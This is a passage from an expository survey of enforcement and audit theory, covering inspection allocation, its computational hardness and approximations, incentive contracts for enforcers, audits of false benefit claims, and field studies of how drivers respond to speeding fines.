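That plan leaves the most harmful site without any inspection, which a city council might find hard to defend. Sharing the inspector's time in proportion to harm gives rates of 0.4, 0.32 and 0.28, none of which reaches a threshold, and prevents only about 85 units. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where a developer responds to audits by deciding how much harm to mitigate in each area. In its counterexample, two areas have equal harm but audits detect problems at different rates,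 and splitting the audits equally is not the best policy. That model has no jump, so proportional inspection can fail for other reasons too.

### Why preventing harm is NP-hard

Choosing which sites to cover is easy for three car parks, but Jalota and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard for many sites. Their proof uses the *partition problem*, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum.

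Let *T* be the sum of the numbers. For each number *w*, the proof creates a site where violations do harm *w* and the threshold is *w*/*T*. Gains that produce these thresholds always exist. The regulator has one inspector who works half the time, so *R* = 1/2.

Covering a site fully takes *w*/*T* of an inspector's time and prevents *w* units of harm, which comes to *T* units per unit of time at every site. Covering it partly prevents only *w* units per unit of time, which is less than *T*. With half an inspector, the regulator can therefore prevent at most *T*/2, and it gets that much only if it spends all its time on fully covered sites. In that case their thresholds add up to 1/2, so their numbers add up to *T*/2, and the list splits evenly. Conversely, if the list splits evenly, covering the sites in one of the groups prevents exactly *T*/2. A fast method for the harm objective would therefore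 also solve the partition problem. (Jalota and colleagues include one more site in their construction, but the argument works without it.)

With the numbers 3, 4, 5 and 6, the regulator can cover the sites for 3 and 6. Their thresholds, 1/6 and 1/3, add up to exactly half of the inspector's time, and the plan prevents 9 of the 18 units. The numbers 4, 5 and 7 cannot be split evenly. The best plan covers the site for 7 and spends the little time left at the site for 5. It prevents about 7.3 units, short of the 8 that an even split would prevent.

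### What the fine has to do with it

If the fine is zero, every threshold is *d*/(*d* + 0) = 1, and people violate unless an inspector is always there. Each site then contributes *Hᵢsᵢ* up to *sᵢ* = 1, with no jump there because the formula for the jump has *k* as a factor. The regulator only has to send its inspectors to the most harmful sites. For the car parks, that means keeping the one inspector at A, which prevents 100 units. Jalota and colleagues conclude that fines are the source of the hardness.

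The harder calculations are not a reason for a regulator to give up fines, since a fine of 20 raises the best result from 100 units to 150. A small fine doesn't make the problem easier in general either. The thresholds depend only on the ratio of gain to fine, so the construction from the partition problem works for any positive fine if the gains are small enough.

The jump is even sharper if the inspector only writes tickets. Coverage below a site's threshold then prevents no harm there, because the drivers have already parked, while coverage at the threshold prevents all of it. Minimizing harm becomes exactly the knapsack problem, with the thresholds as item sizes and one inspector's time as the capacity.

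The jump also depends on everyone at a site having the same gain. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti study a firm that divides an audit budget among several channels through which people can cheat. In their model the response is smooth, so a little more auditing deters a few more people. The firm divides the budget so that the last dollar does the same amount of good in every channel it partly audits. That rule would be misleading at the car parks, because the first hour of inspection prevents the most harm at A, yet the best plan never sends the inspector there.

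A patrol problem can be NP-hard without any jump in behaviour. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) gives an example in which an attacker attacks every target whatever the defender does. The defender chooses which sensors to buy within a budget and can't buy part of a sensor, so this choice is also a knapsack problem. At the car parks, by contrast, the regulator can divide its inspector's time in any proportions, and the all-or-nothing choice comes entirely from the drivers.

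### How well a simple rule does

A greedy rule for the harm objective ranks sites by the harm that full coverage prevents per unit of inspection time, *Hᵢ*/*tᵢ*. This ratio is about 167 at A, 160 at B and 140 at C. The regulator covers A, runs out of time at B, and prevents 132 units of harm, or 88 per cent of the maximum of 150.

Jalota and colleagues prove that a version of this rule always achieves at least half of the optimum. They first replace each site's jump with a straight line, as if half of the threshold prevented half of the harm. The line is never below the true amount, so the best plan under the lines gives an upper bound on the optimum. Finding that plan is a linear program, which the greedy order solves. At the car parks, the plan covers A fully and B up to four-fifths of its threshold, which would prevent 100 + 64 = 164 units if the lines were exact.

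In general, this bound consists of the harm at some fully covered sites plus part of the harm at one last site. The greedy plan prevents at least the first amount, and the best plan that spends all patrol time at one site prevents at least the second. The amounts prevented by the two plans therefore add up to at least the bound, so a regulator that computes both plans and uses the better one prevents at least half of the bound.

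In the worst case, the greedy rule can prevent little more than half as much harm as the best allocation. Suppose an inspector visits a small town one day in ten. One site has a threshold of 0.051 and harm of 52, and two others each have a threshold of 0.05 and harm of 50. The greedy rule covers the first site and has too little time left to cover another, so it prevents about 54 units of harm. Covering the other two sites instead would prevent 100.

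But the same proof shows that the greedy rule never loses more than the harm at one site, the one where patrol time runs out. If the plan covers 200 sites of similar size, it is within about half a per cent of the best. A better method would therefore help a large city much less than a small town.

The rule needs a precaution when there is less than one full-time inspector, because the highest-ranked site may then need more time than the regulator has. Suppose *R* is 0.405, two sites have thresholds of 0.2 and harm of 1 each, and a third has a threshold of 0.41 and harm of 2.2. The third site ranks first, but spending all the available time there falls just short of its threshold and prevents only 0.89 units of harm. Covering the best single site prevents only 1 unit, whereas covering the other two sites prevents slightly more than 2. Jalota and colleagues avoid this mistake by ranking each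 site by what the regulator can achieve there with the time available. The third site then ranks last, and the greedy rule finds the best plan.

Their second guarantee is that the greedy rule with *R* + 1 inspectors prevents at least as much harm as the best plan with *R*. The upper bound left only one site partly covered, and no threshold is above 1, so one more inspector is always enough to cover that site fully. Often a much smaller increase is enough. At the car parks, 10 per cent more inspection time lets the greedy rule cover both A and B, which prevents 180 units of harm.

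Jalota and colleagues take this as a reason to hire another inspector rather than compute the optimum. Another inspector adds 2 per cent to the staff of an agency with 50, but doubles the wage bill of a town with only one, so the town would do better to compare a few plans by hand.

### Getting closer to the optimum

A regulator that wants a better guarantee can combine the greedy rule with trial and error. In a third result, Jalota and colleagues choose a number *m* and try every group of up to *m* sites for full coverage, each time with one further site at various partial rates. They fill the remaining time greedily and keep the best plan. With a small extra amount *δ* of inspection time, this prevents at least

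1 − 1/(*m* + 1)

of the best possible harm.

One of the groups the procedure tries is the *m* most harmful sites that the best plan covers. From there, the greedy step loses at most one site, which does no more harm than any of those *m*, so it accounts for at most 1/(*m* + 1) of the total. If the best plan covers *m* sites or fewer, the procedure tries the whole group and loses nothing. For the car parks, trying all pairs is enough to find B and C.

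For any fixed *m*, the running time is polynomial, so this is a *polynomial-time approximation scheme*. But the running time grows roughly as *n*^(*m*+2) for *n* sites. A guarantee of 90 per cent requires *m* = 9, which means more than 10²² steps for 100 sites. That is too many to be practical, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

Jalota and colleagues leave open whether a fully polynomial scheme exists, in which greater accuracy would take only moderately more time. The structure of the best plan suggests a fairly simple one. The regulator picks one site to cover partly. For the other sites, it builds a table, adding one site at a time, that lists the least inspection time needed to prevent each possible total of harm through full coverage. For each entry, it gives the leftover time to the site it picked and notes the result. Repeating this with each site in turn finds the best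 plan, because some best plan has this form.

If harm comes in whole units, such as the number of violations, this method is exact. The number of steps is about the total harm times the square of the number of sites. For 100 sites and 10,000 drivers, that is 100 million steps, which takes a computer seconds. If the harms are very large numbers or not whole, the regulator can round them to keep the table small, but this loses a small share of the optimum.

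The harm objective is thus hard in a much milder sense than fare inspection on a network, which is strongly NP-hard. Like the knapsack problem, it is hard only when the numbers have many digits, and a city's violation counts have few.

### Limits for each district

Agencies often can't move inspectors around freely. The United States Environmental Protection Agency, for example, may want to keep the number of inspections of water treatment plants within limits in each state and county. Upper limits of this kind only add linear constraints, so a revenue-seeking regulator's problem remains a linear program.

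Limits shared between sites can make the greedy rule perform very badly on the harm objective. Suppose a central car park shares a limit with each of 99 others, so that its inspection rate and that of any one other can add up to at most 0.5. Every threshold is 0.5, there are plenty of inspectors, and the central car park does slightly more harm than any other. The greedy rule covers the central car park first, which uses up all 99 limits, so it protects only that site when it could have protected the other 99.

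This can't happen when the limits form a *hierarchy*, in which any two districts are either separate or nested, like counties within states. Jalota and colleagues use a version of the rule that first divides the inspectors' time among the smallest districts and then plans each district separately, but in one of their five-site examples it prevents only 41 per cent of the possible harm. The guarantees hold again if the agency hires more inspectors and relaxes some limits accordingly. One more inspector for every county is enough to match the best plan under the original limits, and one more for every state is enough to achieve half as much as that plan.

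A police force that assigns officers to separate beats needs only one extra officer in total to get the guarantee of half, and no extra officers if it already has to send at least two to every beat.

### Paying an enforcer to prevent harm

So far the regulator has pursued its own objective, but in practice a government may care about harm while the police department that inspects keeps the fines. In the car park example, the best plan for revenue and the greedy plan for harm both assign probability 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, and they differ only in what indifferent drivers do. An enforcer who inspects A 59.9 per cent of the time collects about 1,840 a day and prevents 92 units of harm. At 60.1 per cent, the drivers at A buy permits, and the enforcer collects about 640 a day and prevents 132 units. An audit of patrol records would not reliably detect this difference of one visit in 500.

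Higher fines widen the gap. If the fine rises from 20 to 100, a regulator that wants to prevent harm can deter all 250 drivers. A revenue-seeking enforcer again stops at the thresholds, which are now much lower, and keeps the inspector at home 44 per cent of the time to avoid deterring violations. Revenue rises to about 4,800, but the harm prevented falls from 92 units to 48. The highest fine is best when the government and its enforcer share either objective, but it can be a bad choice when their objectives differ.

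Jalota and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation of queue-jumping at 448 share-taxi and auto-rickshaw stands in Mumbai. They based it on observations at one stand, where about 80 men arrived in an hour and jumping the queue saved about five minutes, worth 20 rupees at the average wage. They drew the numbers for each stand at random around these averages, so the results illustrate the model and don't measure actual queue-jumping in Mumbai. With 15 inspectors, the revenue plan prevented 44 per cent as much harm as the greedy plan for harm when the fine was 50 rupees, and only 8 per cent as much when it was 500.

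One remedy is a contract under which the government pays the enforcer a share *α* of the value of the harm prevented. The enforcer then maximises

fines + *α* × (value of harm prevented).

Consider a site that the enforcer already inspects at its threshold *t*. If people there switch from violating to complying, the enforcer loses fines of *kNt*. The plan prevents the remaining share 1 − *t* of the harm, for which the government pays *αH*(1 − *t*), with *H* now in money. At the threshold, the expected fine *tk* equals what a violator gains on the days without an inspector, (1 − *t*)*d*. The loss is therefore *Nd*(1 − *t*), the factor 1 − *t* cancels, and the enforcer prefers compliance if

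*αH* ≥ *Nd*.

The payment for the site must at least equal the violators' total gain. The size of the fine doesn't affect this condition, because a higher fine brings in more per ticket but also lowers the threshold.

If the government pays the full value of the harm, *α* = 1, the enforcer wants compliance exactly where the harm exceeds the violators' gain. Becker's theory favours deterrence under the same condition. In this model, the violators' gains enter the enforcer's decision only through the fines it would give up.

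At the car parks, the enforcer also has to consider that time spent inspecting one site can't be spent at another. The table shows the enforcer's best plan for each payment per unit of harm prevented.

| Payment per unit | Inspection at A, B and C | Who complies | Fines | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 22.1 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | Nobody | 1,840 | 92 |
| 22.1 to 50 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | B | 1,000 | 130 |
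| Above 50 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | B and C | 0 | 150 |

Suppose each unit of harm costs the government 100. Without a contract, it gets 92 units prevented for free, a benefit of 9,200. If it pays slightly more than 22.1 per unit, it gets 130 units prevented and keeps about 10,100 after the payment. Paying 50 per unit would secure the best plan but leave the government with 7,500, so it chooses the plan that prevents 130 units.

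Finding the enforcer's best plan under a contract is NP-hard in general, because it becomes the harm problem when fines are very small. The greedy rule still guarantees at least half of what the enforcer could earn. Choosing *α* is simpler for the government, because a higher share never leads an optimising enforcer to prevent less harm. The government can try evenly spaced values of *α* and pick the best. If the ideal share lies between two of them, the enforcer prevents at least as much harm at the higher value, and the extra payment is at most the spacing times the total value of the harm.

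In the Mumbai simulation, Jalota and colleagues mostly assumed that the harm at a stand was *Nd*^1.25, since long waits may hurt honest passengers more than queue-jumpers gain. The best contract then paid half the value of the harm and prevented about 86 per cent as much harm as the greedy plan for harm. The condition above helps explain this result, because with *α* = 0.5 it holds wherever the gain is at least 16 rupees, as it is at about 45 per cent of the simulated stands. If the harm were only *Nd*, the government would have to pay out the harm's full value before the enforcer changed anything, and would have nothing left for itself.

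At the car parks, the government pays about 2,870 for the prevention of 130 units of harm, 92 of which the enforcer would have prevented anyway. Paying only for units beyond the first 92 would cost about 840, just enough to replace the lost fines. The enforcer's incentives would stay the same, because subtracting a fixed amount from the payment doesn't change which plan pays best. To set that amount, however, the government has to know how much harm the enforcer would prevent without a contract.

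## Audits of false reports, 2024 to 2026

Many rules depend on what people report about themselves, unlike parking rules, where an inspector can see who lacks a permit. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* gives the example of Supplemental Security Income, an American benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. Checking every applicant would cost too much, so the agency has to decide which claims to audit. Someone who wants to cheat also has more options than a driver at a car park, because they can choose among several false claims.

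### When claimants lead

*Combatting Misreporting Fraud in Government Benefits Programs* (Jalota, Tsao and Pavone, 2026; first version 2024) reverses the usual order of moves, so that the claimants lead and the administrator follows. Claimants decide how often to lie, knowing how the administrator will react, and the administrator audits a claim only if the audit is worth its cost.

The main application is a benefit that covers the commuting costs of federal employees in Washington, DC, up to $105 a month in 2006. Suppose half of the employees spend $50 a month on commuting and the other half spend $105. An audit costs $75, and the fine for a false claim is $300. An employee who is caught still receives the correct $50.

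Employees who spend $105 have no reason to claim less, so the administrator never needs to audit a claim for $50. Auditing a false claim for $105 gains the administrator $355, which is the fine plus the $55 overpayment saved. If a share *x* of $105 claims is false, an audit brings in $355*x* on average and costs $75, so it pays only if *x* is above 75/355, or 21 per cent. Low-cost employees can keep the share at that level by claiming $105 about 27 per cent of the time, which produces 27 false claims for every 100 true ones.

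For more types, let *q*ₘ be the share of claimants of type *m*, *f*(*m*) the benefit they should get, and π(*s*|*m*) the probability that they claim to be type *s*. Let *o*(*s*, *m*) be the overpayment if they do, or zero if they claim too little. With fine *k* and audit cost *c*, the claimants

maximise the sum over *m* and *s* of *q*ₘπ(*s*|*m*)*f*(*s*),
subject to, for every *s*,
the sum over *m* ≠ *s* of *q*ₘπ(*s*|*m*)[*k* + *o*(*s*, *m*)] ≤ *c* × (the sum over *m* of *q*ₘπ(*s*|*m*)),
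with probabilities that add up to 1 for each type.

The constraint keeps every claim just credible enough that auditing it isn't worthwhile. The only unknowns are the probabilities π(*s*|*m*), so the problem is a single linear program.

The program leaves out every plan that would trigger an audit, because claimants can always improve on such a plan. A liar who is sure to be audited receives the correct benefit minus the fine, so she would gain by telling the truth. If she does, her old false claim also becomes less suspicious when others make it. The program therefore needs to include only one response by the administrator, which is to audit nobody. The patrol problem with the revenue objective became linear in a similar way, once it was restricted to plans under which everyone violates.

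The linear program assumes that claimants choose a reporting plan before learning their own type. Jalota and colleagues prove that the resulting plan is still an equilibrium when claimants do know their type, and that no other equilibrium has larger overpayments. This is the worst equilibrium for the administrator, so the program's value is an upper limit on fraud in any equilibrium.

The model has only one equilibrium with two types of claimant, but it can have more with three. Suppose the correct benefits are $50, $100 and $150, equally common, with a fine of $300 and an audit cost of $25. In the linear program's solution, only the lowest type lies, and overpayments average $3.50 per claimant. In another equilibrium, the two lower types each sometimes claim the next benefit up, and overpayments average $2.47.

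At a share of exactly 21 per cent, the administrator is indifferent between auditing and not auditing. The model assumes no audit in this case, which is the optimistic rule since it breaks the tie in favour of the claimants, who are the leaders. Without this assumption, the two-type example would have no equilibrium, because low-cost employees would want to lie as often as possible while staying strictly below the limit, and there is no highest rate below it.

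### What the order of moves changes

Although the administrator never audits anyone in this equilibrium, the ability to audit cuts overclaiming from 100 to 27 per cent. The reduction requires the administrator to notice and react when an employee starts to lie more often. A real agency sees claims but cannot observe how likely any one person is to lie.

In an appendix, Jalota and colleagues therefore consider employees who take the audit rate as given. The linear program's limit on fraud still holds, but the administrator may now audit. This version is the inspection game, and in the example low-cost employees are indifferent between lying and telling the truth when the audit rate is 55/355, or 15.5 per cent.

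The table applies these formulas to 4,000 employees and adds the case where the administrator commits first. The loss is overpayments plus audit costs, minus fines.

| Who commits first | Low-cost employees who overclaim | Audit rate for $105 claims | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and audits are impossible | 100% | 0% | $110,000 |
| Employees | 27% | 0% | $29,500 |
| Nobody | 27% | 15.5% | $29,500 |
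| Administrator | 0% | just over 15.5% | $23,200 |

The second and third rows have the same loss because an audit brings in exactly what it costs when 21 per cent of the claims are false. But employees with low costs gain almost $15 a month on average from lying when the employees lead, and nothing when nobody leads.

In another variant, the cost of an audit varies, and only the administrator knows it on the day. If the cost is equally likely to take any value in some range, the linear program becomes a *second-order cone program*, a convex problem that standard solvers can still handle. With more than two types, its solution gives an upper limit on what claimants can gain but may not be an equilibrium.

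### Too small a budget

A limited audit budget can leave the game without any equilibrium. Suppose there are two employees and the administrator can spend only $4 a month, which pays for a 5 per cent chance of auditing one of them. The administrator spends it on whichever employee lies more often.

A low-cost employee who always lies and attracts all the auditing still gains about $36 on average, compared with $15 from lying 27 per cent of the time, so neither employee stays at that safe level. Each prefers to lie slightly less often than the other, who then receives all the audits. They undercut each other until both lie about 66 per cent of the time. Below that rate, always lying is more profitable even with the audits, so one employee returns to it, the other moves up to just below 100 per cent, and the undercutting starts again.

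An equilibrium exists once always lying is no better than the safe level. For two types this requires a budget of at least

*c* × Δ*f* × (1 − *p*)/(*k* + Δ*f*),

where Δ*f* is the difference between the two benefits and *p* the safe probability of lying. In the example this is $8.51. For more types, Jalota and colleagues prove that a budget of *c*Δ*f*/(*k* + Δ*f*) is always enough, where Δ*f* is now the largest difference between two benefits. That would be $11.62 here.

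The required budget doesn't grow with the number of employees, so $8.51 would be enough for all 4,000. This is because an equilibrium only requires that no one can gain by deviating alone, and the administrator can direct the whole budget at any one person who deviates. If groups of employees can coordinate their lies, the budget has to grow with the size of the largest group. For groups of up to 150 people, it comes to about $1,280, which is still little compared with the overpayments.

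Jalota and colleagues compared such costs with an investigation by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress. The investigation examined 4,000 employees who had claimed about $4 million in 2006, and found about $1 million of it potentially fraudulent, or $83,333 a month. In the model, the audit budget and overpayments together came to less than this for audit costs of $25, $75 and $125, whatever the share of low-cost employees. The highest total was about $77,500, when an audit cost $125 and 35 per cent of employees had low costs. The total is lower with fewer low-cost employees because there is less to overclaim, and lower with more of them because claims for $105 become suspicious sooner.

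These figures don't predict what audits would have saved in Washington. The $50 commuting cost is an illustrative guess, and the $300 fine comes from airport customs. The model also has everyone lie whenever they would gain from it, but many of the employees investigated may have been honest whether or not anyone checked.

### When the auditor leads

In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, the auditor again leads and announces a probability *p*ₖ of auditing each report *k*. There are a very large number of claimants. If they have several equilibria, they settle on the one worst for the auditor, which is a version of the pessimistic rule.

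Let *b*ₖ be the payment for report *k*, and *P*ₖ the penalty for making that report falsely. A false report of *k* is worth

*b*ₖ − *p*ₖ*P*ₖ

on average. The liar's true type does not appear in this formula, so all liars agree on which false report is best. If the best lie is worth *u*, people entitled to more than *u* tell the truth and people entitled to less lie. The reports therefore have a threshold structure, with all the liars below some type and all the honest claimants above it.

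Suppose the payments are 1, 2 and 3 and the penalties are 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. The auditor checks 20 per cent of middle reports and 40 per cent of top reports. Falsely claiming the middle payment is then worth 2 − 0.7 = 1.3, and falsely claiming the top one is worth 3 − 1.8 = 1.2, so the lowest type claims the middle payment and everyone else is honest.

This policy wastes some audits. The auditor could lower the rate for top reports almost to 38 per cent, where that lie would also be worth 1.3, without changing anybody's behaviour. In general, the rates that make every lie worth *u* are

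*p*ₖ = (*b*ₖ − *u*)/*P*ₖ.

The auditor can steer liars to a particular report by auditing every other tempting report very slightly more. The tempting reports are much like the tight constraints in audit games, except that the auditor faces many types at once.

Once the rates have this form, the auditor only has to choose the lowest honest type, the report that liars use, and the value *u*. Between two neighbouring payments, the auditor's result changes linearly with *u*, so the best *u* is next to one of the two. This leaves about *m*² policies to compare for *m* types. With 100 types, that is about 10,000 policies, compared with 10²⁰⁰ possible combinations of reports.

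The algorithm keeps running totals of how many people lie under each threshold and what their lies cost, so it can evaluate each policy in a fixed number of steps and takes total time proportional to *m*². No method can do better in general, because reading how much each possible lie costs the auditor already takes *m*² steps.

The algorithm finds a policy as close to the best result as desired, but there may be no exact optimum. A two-type example illustrates this. Half of the claimants are entitled to 1 and the other half to 2, the penalty for falsely claiming 2 is 4, and an audit costs 1. Before payments and audits, an honest low claimant is worth 3 to the auditor, a high claimant 4, and a low claimant who lies nothing. If *p* is the audit rate for high reports, the auditor's average result is

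*p* if all low claimants lie, and 2 − *p*/2 if they tell the truth.

Low claimants gain by lying if 2 − 4*p* > 1, or *p* < 0.25. At a rate of 0.26, everyone is honest and the auditor's payoff is 1.87. As the rate falls toward 0.25, the payoff approaches 1.875. At exactly 0.25, low claimants are indifferent, so they lie under the pessimistic rule and the auditor's payoff drops to 0.25.

The regulator of the three car parks had the same difficulty but no inspection time left to break the tie, whereas the auditor here can always pay for a few more audits. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* proves that the best achievable results under the optimistic and pessimistic rules are equal if penalties rise no faster than payments in percentage terms. This condition covers the common case where the penalty is a fixed charge plus a multiple of the payment.

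The auditor is sometimes better off allowing false reports. In simulations with three types, when almost everyone was entitled to the top payment, letting everyone claim it was cheaper than paying for audits. An auditor that maximised its own result was also stricter than one that maximised total welfare, because a false claim costs the auditor more than it costs society as a whole.

An auditor with a fixed budget announces a rule for adjusting audit rates to the reports it receives. To make lying unprofitable even if everyone claims $105, the auditor in the Washington example must be able to check more than 15.5 per cent of all 4,000 claims, or about 620 audits costing $46,500. With that capacity, it can enforce honesty and will need only about 310 audits, because half of the employees will then claim $50. With less capacity, everyone claiming $105 remains an equilibrium, and a pessimistic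 auditor has to expect it.

The budgets of $46,500 and $8.51 differ because they assume different numbers of people can change their behaviour at once. The $8.51 budget protects against one employee, or one group, whose change of behaviour the administrator can see. An agency that sees only the claims would be safer planning for $46,500.

### An audit as a price on faking

A lender or employer often chooses what to ask applicants as well as what to check. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti study a firm that gives each feature of an application a weight, accepts applicants whose total score is high enough, and sets a separate audit rate for each feature that applicants can fake. The firm moves first by publishing the scoring rule and the audit rates.

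In the paper's example, a loan applicant is one point short of acceptance. Acceptance is worth 1 and getting caught is worth −1, so a faker who is caught ends up 2 worse off than one who isn't. An audit rate of *p* therefore lowers the expected payoff from faking by 2*p*.

| Way to gain the point | Cost without audits | With 5% audits | With 40% audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn more income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
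| Earn a credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fake the income figure | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Fake the asset figure | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The applicant fakes the asset figure at an audit rate of 5 per cent and earns the credential at 40 per cent. Faking assets saves 0.4 compared with earning the credential, so a rate of 0.4/2 = 20 per cent is enough to deter it, and 15 per cent is enough to deter faking income. At exactly these rates the applicant is indifferent and, under the optimistic rule, stays honest.

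Without audits, a firm has to give the asset figure little weight, even if the figure is informative about honest applicants. Audits let the firm keep using it. A larger weight usually makes faking more attractive because a smaller lie closes the gap, but the firm can raise the audit rate to match.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that the scoring rule affects audit planning only through what honest improvement would cost each applicant and how much faking each feature would save. The firm can therefore find the best audits for each possible scoring rule and then pick the best rule. For a fixed number of features, this takes time polynomial in the number of applicant types.

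These results assume that the costs of improving and faking are proportional to the points gained, and that a large lie is no easier to detect than a small one. An applicant then has no reason to fake more than one feature. If larger lies are easier to detect, several small lies can be safer than one large one, and the simple price for each feature no longer applies.

### Several ways to cheat

The audit problem is easy if each person who might lie would only ever fake one particular feature. The number of people who stop faking income, for example, then depends only on the audit rate for income, so the firm can set the rate for each feature separately.

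For example, suppose 100 people would fake assets and 50 would fake income. For each feature, savings from faking range from 0 to 1, and the number of people falls linearly to zero as savings rise. Each person deterred is worth 1 to the firm, and auditing a feature at rate *p* costs 100*p*. If getting caught costs a person 2, the audits deter *N*(4*p* − 4*p*²) of *N* would-be fakers. The best rate satisfies 4*N*(1 − 2*p*) = 100, which gives 37.5 per cent for assets and 25 per cent for income. About 6 per cent of those who would fake assets and 25 per cent of those who would fake income still do so, because deterring them would cost the firm more than it would gain.

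The audit rates are no longer independent once people can choose between several ways to cheat. The applicant in the table stops faking only if the firm audits both assets at 20 per cent and income at 15 per cent. If it audits only assets, the applicant fakes income instead. Fare evaders with several routes create a similar problem.

If there is also a cap on total inspection, the problem is as hard as *densest-k-subgraph*, the problem of finding the *k* points of a network with the most links among them. In the proof, each point represents a feature, and each link represents an applicant who can fake either of the two features it connects. Honest improvement costs 2, faking costs 1, and getting caught costs 2, so deterring an applicant requires an audit rate of at least one half on both features. The audit rates can sum to at most *k*/2, which is enough to audit *k* features at that rate.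 The number of applicants deterred is then the number of links among the chosen features.

The firm's problem is NP-hard because finding a group of 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other is a special case of it. If each feature is a user and each applicant is a friendship between two users, a firm that can cover 300 features can deter 44,850 applicants exactly when such a group exists.

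The audit problem is also much harder to approximate than the patrol problem, where a greedy rule guarantees at least half of the optimum. Under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption that certain logic problems take exponential time, no polynomial-time method for the audit problem can guarantee any fixed share of the optimum.

But the difficulty disappears if the firm pays for each inspection and has no cap. In an example with three features and three applicants, each applicant can fake a different pair of features, covering a feature costs 0.8, and deterring an applicant is worth 1. Covering one feature deters nobody and loses 0.8. Covering two deters one applicant and loses 0.6. Covering all three deters all three applicants and gains 0.6.

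Auditing one feature thus makes auditing others more valuable, a property called *supermodularity*. It allows known algorithms to find the best plan in polynomial time, even when applicants have different thresholds for each feature. It also means that if two sets of features are both optimal to cover, covering both sets together is optimal too. If there is a cap, however, the combined set may exceed it, and the firm then has to choose between the two.

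A firm with a cap on inspections can't always find its best plan by giving inspections a hypothetical price and adjusting it until the plan fits the cap. With the three features above, the best plan covers all of them if the price per feature is below 1 and none if it is above 1, so no price leads a firm that can cover only two features to its best plan.

The polynomial method also requires the firm to care only about people who stop faking. If the firm gets equal credit for catching those who continue, supermodularity can fail with just three features. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti do not determine how hard the capped problem is when the firm gets full credit for catches.

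The problem's hardness may matter little to a lender that checks only a few features. For a fixed number of features, a computer can find the best audit rates in time polynomial in the number of applicant types, even with overlapping ways to cheat and an inspection cap. The best rates lie at a point where enough of the limits hold exactly, such as an applicant's deterrence threshold or the inspection cap, and the computer can try all such points. The hardness proof also relies on applicants differing in what they can fake. Nobody yet knows whether the problem stays hard when faking a given feature costs everyone the same.

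## How people respond to fines, and what a regulator can learn about it

The algorithms for patrols and audits treat each person's deterrence threshold as known and assume that people change their behaviour exactly at that threshold. If people respond to the expected fine, doubling the fine should deter as much as doubling the chance of getting caught. None of the recent field studies varied both the fine and the chance of getting caught, so each tests only part of the theory.

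### Speeding fines in Queensland and Finland

On 1 July 2022 the Australian state of Queensland raised all its speeding fines. For drivers 11 or 12 km/h over the limit, the fine rose from A$183 to A$431, and the number of demerit points rose from one to three. The points stayed the same at all other speeds. A driver who collects 12 points within three years can lose their licence.

Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026), in *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence*, compared drivers caught by fixed cameras in the 150 days before the change with those caught in the 150 days after, 149,755 offences in all. They checked who got another speeding fine within a year. Among drivers 11 or 12 km/h over the limit, reoffending fell by 4.6 percentage points, from a base of 34.8 per cent. At other speeds it fell by 0.9 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. They repeated the overall calculation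 for 20 dates between 2015 and 2019 and found no significant fall at any of them.

The comparison can't fully separate the effect of points from that of fines, because the drivers who got extra points were also the only ones whose fine more than doubled. Drivers caught just before the change faced the new fines for most of the following year, like those caught after it. Gauriot and Wisniewska also counted only repeat offences more than 150 days after the first, when everybody faced the new penalties, and the difference in reoffending was still 4.6 points. That difference must therefore come from the penalty that drivers had already received.

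A driver who knows the rules has no reason to respond to the size of the last fine, because the next one will be the same either way. But two more points bring the driver closer to losing the licence, so the next offence has more serious consequences. The pattern in Queensland therefore roughly matches what exact best response predicts. The estimated effect at 11 or 12 km/h was also larger for drivers who already had at least two points. The study supports the view that drivers respond to severity, in the form of a threatened suspension, but it provides little evidence on whether higher fines deter people who haven't been caught.

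The evidence on whether drivers responded to the higher penalties is mixed. The number of fines per fixed camera didn't change when the penalties rose, but these cameras have warning signs in front of them. Fines per mobile camera fell, which could be due to slower driving or to a change in how the cameras were used. In a survey a year later, two thirds of drivers could not identify the new lowest speeding bracket, so many did not know the fines well enough to compare them with anything.

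A car's owner can also respond to a fine by naming someone else as the driver, who then takes over the fine and the points. Mobile cameras may photograph a car only from behind, which makes a false name harder to disprove. Before the change, owners transferred about 1.6 per cent of mobile-camera fines. Afterwards the rate for 11 or 12 km/h was 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher, while other speeds and fixed cameras showed no clear rise. The estimated jump on the day of the change was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.112), so the evidence is mainly the persistent rise over the following months. The records don't show which transfers were honest. If some were false, drivers had a third option besides complying and paying, much like fare evaders who switch routes.

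Finland has no demerit points, and its fines for serious speeding depend on income. Kaila (2026) compared drivers on either side of a speed at which the penalty jumps. Gauriot and Wisniewska report that, in this study, a €200 increase in the fine reduced reoffending by 15 per cent over the next six months, but the effect had disappeared after twelve months. Drivers on both sides of the jump face the same rules the next time, so exact best response predicts no difference in their reoffending. The result supports the view that drivers respond to the severity of fines they have experienced, and that this response fades as they forget.

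Getting caught may affect reoffending more than the size of the fine. In a Czech study, Dušek and Traxler (2021) found that a ticket cut reoffending by 70 per cent, while a larger fine had only a small and uncertain additional effect. One explanation is that a ticket changes what drivers believe about their chance of being caught. In Florida, however, Gonçalves and Mello (2023) found that a fine $125 higher reduced the chance of a new traffic offence in the next year by 1.6 percentage points.

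### Inspectors in uniform

The Swiss bus operator PostAuto sends out some fare inspectors in uniform and others in plain clothes. The fine is the same in both cases, so any difference in results has to come from detection. *Visible or Covert?* uses 178,686 inspection records from 2025, grouped by bus line, month, time of day and type of inspection. This grouping gives roughly 21,000 observations, fewer than 1,500 of which involve uniformed inspectors.

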